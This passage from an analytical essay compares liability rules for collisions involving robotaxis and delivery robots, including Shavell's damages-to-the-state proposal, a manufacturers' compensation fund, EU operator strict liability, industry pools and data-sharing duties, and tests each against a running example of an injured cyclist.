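Only the payment to the state makes each owner bear the whole loss of 200, and this affects which vehicles people buy. Suppose a safer vehicle costs 4 more, and every 40 of them prevent one accident. Each one saves society 200/40 = 5 on average, so it is worth the extra 4. But if an accident costs the owner only 100, the safer vehicle saves the owner 2.5 on average, so the owner chooses the cheaper one.

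The liability rule also affects how far the machines travel. If an extra 1,000 miles causes 0.015 more accidents on average, it costs society 3 but the owner only 1.5. An owner who values those miles at 2 will have the machine travel them, even though they do more harm than good.

Making manufacturers pay instead of owners changes nothing in Shavell's model. Each manufacturer pays 100 for the harm its vehicle does to the other vehicle, and recovers the cost from its customers through a fee per mile. The customers are compensated for their own losses but pay the fee, so an accident still costs each of them 100. Liability also gives manufacturers no extra reason to build safer cars, because without it buyers would already pay more for a car that was less likely to cost them 100.

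A fault rule does better in the model. A manufacturer that pays for harm to the other vehicle only when its own vehicle is less safe than it should be will build a safe enough vehicle to avoid paying. People still travel too much, because nobody charges them for the other side's loss. Shavell also doubts that courts could set the right standard for every feature, for example by deciding whether a car's sensors should detect black ice.

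These results depend on several assumptions. Every accident involves exactly two vehicles, and both owners lose the same amount. Buyers know how safe each vehicle is, manufacturers compete, and nobody rents a vehicle. The owners are strangers who decide separately, and they treat a 10% chance of losing 100 the same as a certain loss of 10.

If two robotaxis from the same fleet collide, the company already bears the whole loss of 200, and paying the state would raise its cost to 400. Shavell accepts that his rule would make owners too cautious if they decided jointly how careful to be, so the rule would probably need an exception for collisions within a fleet.

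Losses are also unequal when a car hits a delivery robot. If the robot's owner loses 90 and the car's owner loses 10, strict liability swaps the two amounts, so the car's owner bears 90 and the robot's owner bears 10. The car's owner then has much more reason to be careful and the robot's owner much less, but neither bears the full loss of 100.

The main objection to Shavell's rule is that victims would receive no damages. Wagner, in *Double Liability for Autonomous Verhicles?*, calls the idea "outlandish" and thinks lawmakers are very unlikely to accept it. Wagner notes that Shavell builds on his own 1980 work, and that the proposal resembles a "double liability rule" that Finsinger and Pauly put forward in 1990. Wagner points out that if all three are right, liability law has developed in the wrong direction for more than two thousand years.

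Shavell replies that people can insure themselves against their own losses, which costs less than suing. This works well for damaged cars, since many owners already have such insurance, but poorly for a cyclist who can't work again and has no disability cover.

Shavell also admits that the rule would give both sides a reason to hide accidents. In the example, two owners who did not report their accident would save 200 between them. Shavell expects electronic records to solve this if the law requires the systems that hold them to report accidents. But the companies control most of those records today, and a victim who would receive nothing has less reason to report the accident.

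### When a bystander suffers the whole loss

In the running example, nearly all the harm falls on the cyclist, so the two companies' payments don't cancel out. Shavell thinks ordinary strict liability may work tolerably well in such cases, as long as careless victims can't recover, because the injurer already pays for all the harm.

That reasoning works less well with two injurers. If Company A expects to pay 30% of such claims, preventing a $1,000,000 injury saves it only $300,000. It would reject an improvement that cost $400,000 per injury prevented, even though the improvement would be worth making. Under Shavell's rule, each company would pay the state $1,000,000, so Company A would make the improvement.

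Under one possible compromise, one company would pay the cyclist $1,000,000 and the other would pay the state the same amount. The cyclist would receive full compensation, and each company would pay the full amount of the loss. But the state would have to justify collecting $1,000,000 on top of the cyclist's compensation.

*Car accidents in the age of robots* (De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues, 2021) includes bystanders directly in its model. In the model, one manufacturer sells autonomous cars, and drivers choose between those and ordinary cars. The manufacturer first decides whether to invest in better technology, then sets the price of its cars. Buyers of its cars no longer have to drive carefully or pay for accidents.

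De Chiara and colleagues find that a negligence rule leads to too few autonomous cars and too little investment in making them safer. Suppose a driver values the effort of driving carefully at 30 a year, and the accidents that still happen cause bystanders an average of 20 a year in harm. Under negligence, a careful driver isn't liable for that harm and would pay only up to 30 a year for an autonomous car. Under strict liability, the same driver would pay up to 50. Strict liability for both drivers and the manufacturer does better than negligence, though it still falls short of the ideal. Its advantage is smaller if bystanders can also prevent accidents, because negligence gives them a reason to be careful.

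In this model, people use autonomous cars as much as they can because the manufacturer pays for the accidents. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that when the car causes an accident, the user should also pay someone other than the victim, such as the state. The victim would still receive damages, unlike in Shavell's proposal. A robotaxi company may not need this rule, since it can include the cost of accidents in its fares.

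Other models give different results. According to De Chiara and colleagues' summary, Friedman and Talley (2019) found that some negligence rules are efficient while human drivers and autonomous cars share the roads. Di and colleagues (2019) found that people may drive less carefully if they think autonomous cars have made the roads safer.

These proposals don't settle the running example. Shavell's formal model has two autonomous vehicles but no bystander. De Chiara and colleagues' model includes bystanders, but the risk of an accident depends on only one car at a time. The models are most useful for showing how a seemingly strict rule can leave a company bearing only part of the cost of the harm.

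### A fund paid for by manufacturers

*Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (Abraham and Rabin, 2019) proposes replacing most lawsuits over automated cars with a national fund. It compares the fund to workers' compensation, under which US employers pay for injuries at work without anyone having to prove fault.

Manufacturers of highly automated vehicles would pay into a fund that would compensate anyone whose injury arose from the operation of such a vehicle, including passengers, pedestrians and cyclists. Victims wouldn't have to show that the vehicle was defective. In return, they would lose the right to sue the manufacturer or its suppliers, except for punitive damages.

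The fund would cover medical expenses, less small contributions by the patient. It would also pay up to $1 million in lost wages and up to $500,000 for pain and suffering from permanent or long-term injuries. The cyclist would therefore receive nearly all of the $600,000 in medical costs and lost earnings assumed earlier. A fixed schedule would determine how much of the $400,000 for pain and suffering the fund paid.

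Abraham and Rabin note that few Americans have enough insurance against long-term disability, which weakens Shavell's argument that victims can insure themselves. They also cite research from the 1980s in which legal fees took 45 cents of every dollar spent on car accident cases, and another study which estimated that a true no-fault system would spend only about 7 cents of each dollar on such costs.

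At first the fund would charge each manufacturer according to its market share. Once it had enough data, it would charge each one according to the number and size of the claims its vehicles generated. Suppose Company B and its rival, Company C, are the only manufacturers, and the fund pays out $50 million a year:

| | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of vehicles** | 80% | 20% |
| **Claims from its vehicles** | $30 million | $20 million |
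| **Bill based on market share** | $40 million | $10 million |
| **Bill based on claims** | $30 million | $20 million |

Charging by market share gives Company C little reason to improve safety. Preventing a $1,000,000 injury would reduce its bill by only $200,000, and Company B would save the other $800,000. Charging by claims largely fixes this when only one vehicle is involved.

If two automated vehicles injure a bystander, Abraham and Rabin would let the victim choose which vehicle's manufacturer to claim against, and that manufacturer couldn't recover anything from the other. They expect the choices to be random, so that the costs even out between manufacturers.

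This rule is cheap to run because nobody has to divide the blame. But suppose Companies B and C have 100 joint accidents, each costing $1,000,000, and Company C's cars behaved badly in all of them. If victims choose at random, each company pays about $50 million. Company C still has a reason to improve, but Company B pays just as much. In practice, many victims would probably name the car that hit them, even if another car had forced it to swerve.

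Under one proposal, injured passengers would claim against the manufacturer of the vehicle they were in. Abraham and Rabin argue that this would give manufacturers a reason to design cars that cope with other companies' failures. For example, if Company C's car failed to send a warning and Company B's passenger was hurt, Company B would pay. But Shavell's model suggests that when each manufacturer pays only for its own customers, neither has a financial reason to protect the people in the other car.

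Abraham and Rabin designed the fund for cars, so it might not cover Company A's delivery robot. Company B would then pay for the cyclist's injury through its contributions to the fund. The cyclist could probably still sue Company A, since their proposal would allow ordinary claims against parties outside the fund who helped cause an accident.

The fund is also a long way off. Abraham and Rabin would start it when 25% of registered vehicles in the US are highly automated, which is over 70 million of the country's more than 280 million. Waymo had about 4,000 in October 2026.

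### Commercial and technological units

Abraham and Rabin would leave manufacturers and their suppliers to divide costs by contract. A European proposal would instead let the victim claim directly against every company in a group whose products work together.

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies' *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), a report for the European Commission, calls such a group of products a "commercial and technological unit". The companies must cooperate, by contract or in a similar way, to provide its different parts. A court would consider three things:

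- whether the companies market the parts together
- how much the parts depend on each other technically
- how specific or exclusive the combination is

In the report's example, a burglar breaks into a smart home and the alarm system fails to alert the police. One company made the alarm, another made the smart-home equipment, and a third runs the software platform that connects them. The three have detailed contracts about how their products work together and are marketed. If the owner can show that the fault lay somewhere among these products, but cannot show which one, all three companies are jointly and severally liable.

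The internet provider is normally outside the unit because smart-home equipment works with any provider. It might belong to the unit if the companies sold its service as part of the package.

The Expert Group argues that a customer whose alarm has parts from several companies shouldn't be worse off than one who bought the whole alarm from a single manufacturer. Otherwise, companies might split up their products to make it harder to work out who was responsible. The companies are also better able than the customer to control how their products interact and to agree in advance who pays.

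The unit also matters when companies divide the damages. Suppose the robotaxi's body and driving software came from separate vendors that formed a unit, and a court assigned 20% of the responsibility to the carmaker, 50% to the software vendor and 30% to Company A. If Company A had paid the cyclist $1,000,000, it could recover $700,000 from either vendor. If the software vendor were bankrupt, the carmaker would bear that vendor's $500,000 share.

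Two rival robotaxi companies would almost never form a unit. They compete for passengers, their cars work without each other, and neither chose the other as a partner. Sharing a street connects them much less than sharing an internet provider, which normally isn't enough to form a unit.

The two companies could come closer if both joined a traffic system that collected their cars' planned paths and told each car when to wait. The cars would then depend on each other technically, and the companies would have a contract, at least with the system's operator. A court might still decide that the combination wasn't specific enough if any company could join. A warehouse operator that buys a fleet controller and two makes of robot as a package has a much better case.

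Companies might avoid useful cooperation if it could cause their machines to form a unit. Company B's lawyers might advise against sharing planned paths if doing so exposed the company to joint liability for Company C's mistakes. Lawmakers could avoid this by exempting systems whose only purpose is safety.

Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2026) also focus on cooperation in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*. They argue that developing, deploying and using a complex technology are not separate stages. They explore filling gaps in liability with shared responsibilities and fiduciary duties (duties to look after someone else's interests). This approach suits a boatbuilder and its software supplier better than two companies whose machines meet by chance.

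### Strict liability for operators

Another of the Expert Group's proposals would help the cyclist more by making operators strictly liable for technology that can typically cause significant harm in public places, including delivery robots above a certain weight and speed. If Company A's robot met that threshold, both companies would be liable even if neither machine was defective, and the cyclist could collect the full $1,000,000 from either. Under the 2024 EU Directive, the cyclist gets nothing if neither machine was defective.

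Bertolini and Episcopo (2021), in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, object that this adds defendants without making clear how the operator's liability relates to the manufacturer's. They accept that joint liability simplifies the victim's first claim and encourages companies to agree in advance who pays. But they worry that victims will sue the weaker defendant, such as a car's owner, who may lack the money or incentive to pursue the manufacturer. The manufacturer could then avoid paying for its own mistakes.

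One proposal is a single "entry point", a party that the law names in advance as the defendant for every first claim. That party could buy insurance and include the cost in its prices. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, similarly recommends strict liability for high-risk systems with a single responsible operator.

A single defendant is easy to name when one machine injures someone, but when two operators' machines are involved, the law needs a rule for choosing between the operators. A simple rule would hold liable the operator of the machine that touched the victim, which is Company B in the running example. Company A would then have little reason to stop its robots reversing into traffic, unless Company B could recover part of the damages from Company A.

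### An industry pool

Some accidents involve so many machines that holding one company responsible makes little sense. Suppose 12 robotaxis from four companies are driving in a line. One slows slightly, each car behind brakes a little harder than the one in front, and the last one swerves into a pedestrian. Every car may have responded reasonably to the one ahead.

The legal scholars Beckers and Teubner, in *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), propose a separate rule for interconnected AI systems, which they call "crowds". When nobody can identify a single responsible actor, a collective fund financed by the industry pays. They propose two other rules, one for individual software agents and one for cases where a human and an AI system act inseparably. Their *Responsibility for algorithmic misconduct* defends this three-rule approach as a middle path between one rule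 for everything and a different rule for every sector.

The running example probably wouldn't qualify for the pool, because only two machines were involved and investigators can identify both. The pool fits the line of 12 robotaxis much better. It would compensate the pedestrian without requiring a court to decide which car's braking was the cause.

The weakness of a shared compensation pool is that each company saves little by preventing an accident. If a company pays 10% of the pool's costs, preventing a $1,000,000 injury saves it $100,000. Missing evidence could even save a company money. If its logs would make it liable for $700,000 of that injury, but the logs disappear and the pool pays instead, its cost falls to $100,000. The pool would therefore need the power to recover the full amount from any company that failed to keep the required records.

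Other scholars have suggested funds or insurance for similar cases. In *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around*, Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2021) propose a fund because they think existing liability law can't assign responsibility for some harm from AI. In *Liability for AI*, Zech (2021) suggests that social insurance might cover cases where it is no longer clear who controls a risk. If taxpayers funded that insurance, companies would have even less reason to prevent accidents than under an industry pool.

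### Contracts, shared insurance and shared data

Companies could settle some liability questions by contract, without new laws. Offshore oil companies and their contractors often sign "knock-for-knock" agreements, under which each company bears its own losses, whoever was at fault. If two companies operating autonomous cars signed one, each would repair its own cars after a collision and would not need to examine the other's logs.

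In Shavell's model, having each company bear its own losses has the same effect as strict liability between the two, because each bears 100 either way. It also saves the legal costs. But it works less well between a car and a delivery robot. If a typical collision wrecks a $5,000 robot and does $500 of damage to the car, the robot's company would bear about 90% of the losses and would probably want something in return.

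Such a contract can't take away the cyclist's right to sue, because the cyclist never signed it. The companies could still agree on fixed shares for injury claims, perhaps 70% for the car's company and 30% for the robot's. That would save money on small claims, but on a $1,000,000 injury claim, a clearly blameless company would still owe at least $300,000.

A warehouse could cover all its robot vendors under one insurance policy, as large construction projects often do with their contractors. The insurer would pay an injured visitor without first deciding whose robot was at fault. It could also demand records from every vendor and charge more for robots with a bad safety history. If it charged every vendor the same rate, careful vendors would help pay for accidents caused by careless ones.

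The Expert Group thinks compulsory insurance suits technology that causes frequent or severe harm, especially if the operator couldn't afford to compensate victims. But it warns that insurers may refuse to cover new risks they can't calculate, in which case requiring insurance could keep the technology off the market. The group recommends no-fault funds mainly for harm from unidentified or uninsured technology. Because insurers may refuse cover, Bertolini and Episcopo want these funds to play a larger part.

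A city could also make data sharing a condition of operating there. For the running example, such a rule might work like this:

1. Company B's robotaxi detects that it has hit someone and sends out the time and place.
2. Every licensed machine that was within 100 metres saves its records from the previous minute.
3. An independent investigator collects the records, so rivals don't see each other's trade secrets.

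Company A's robot would save its data even though it had touched nothing. False alarms would cause some unnecessary copying, but a minute of data takes up little storage.

The Expert Group proposes a penalty for missing records that could support such a rule. If a machine should have kept a log and didn't, or the company refuses reasonable access to it, the court would presume whatever the victim needed the log to prove. Company A would then have to show that its robot had a good reason to reverse. This goes further than the 2024 Directive, whose presumption for undisclosed evidence applies only if a court ordered the company to disclose it.

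Bertolini and Episcopo point out that access to a log may not help much, because the victim still has to pay someone to find and interpret the relevant part. A company could hand over everything and still leave the cyclist unable to prove the case. The city could require each company to explain its records to the investigator.

### The proposals applied to the cyclist

The table applies each proposal to the original accident. It assumes that the manufacturers' fund covers robotaxis but not delivery robots.

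| | Who pays the cyclist | Who has reason to prevent the next accident | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Damages to the state** | The cyclist's own insurer, if any | Both companies, strongly | Both machines were causes |
| **Manufacturers' fund** | The fund | Company B; Company A only if someone sues it | The injury arose from the robotaxi's operation |
| **Commercial and technological unit** | No change, because the companies don't form one | No change | No change |
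| **Strict liability for operators** | Either company | Both, according to their final shares | Each machine was a cause; more to divide the cost |
| **Industry pool** | Probably not the pool, because both machines are known | Every member, weakly, when the pool pays | Nobody can identify a single responsible actor |
| **Knock-for-knock contract** | No change | No change for injuries to bystanders | None for damage to the machines |
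| **Shared insurance** | The shared insurer | Both, if premiums reflect each company's record | An insured machine was a cause |
| **Data-sharing duty** | No change | Both, because fault is easier to prove | The duty supplies evidence |

Strict liability for operators is probably best for the cyclist, because it provides full compensation even if neither machine was defective. Shavell's rule gives the companies stronger incentives but leaves the cyclist worse off.

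A rule that requires little evidence can also leave the cheapest precaution untaken. Suppose Company A could spend $50,000 to make its robots check behind them before reversing, while Company B would have to slow its whole fleet near delivery robots, which would cost $2 million a year. Under the manufacturers' fund, Company B would pay for the injuries and Company A might pay nothing. Company B would be willing to give Company A the $50,000 to make the change, but it would first have to learn why the robot reversed.

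Data sharing would help with that whichever rule decided who paid. It could start sooner than most of the other proposals. The manufacturers' fund needs an act of Congress and tens of millions of automated vehicles, whereas a city that already licenses delivery robots could add a data-sharing condition when it renews their permits. Robotaxis may need a state rule instead, because in some states, including California, they are licensed by state agencies rather than cities.
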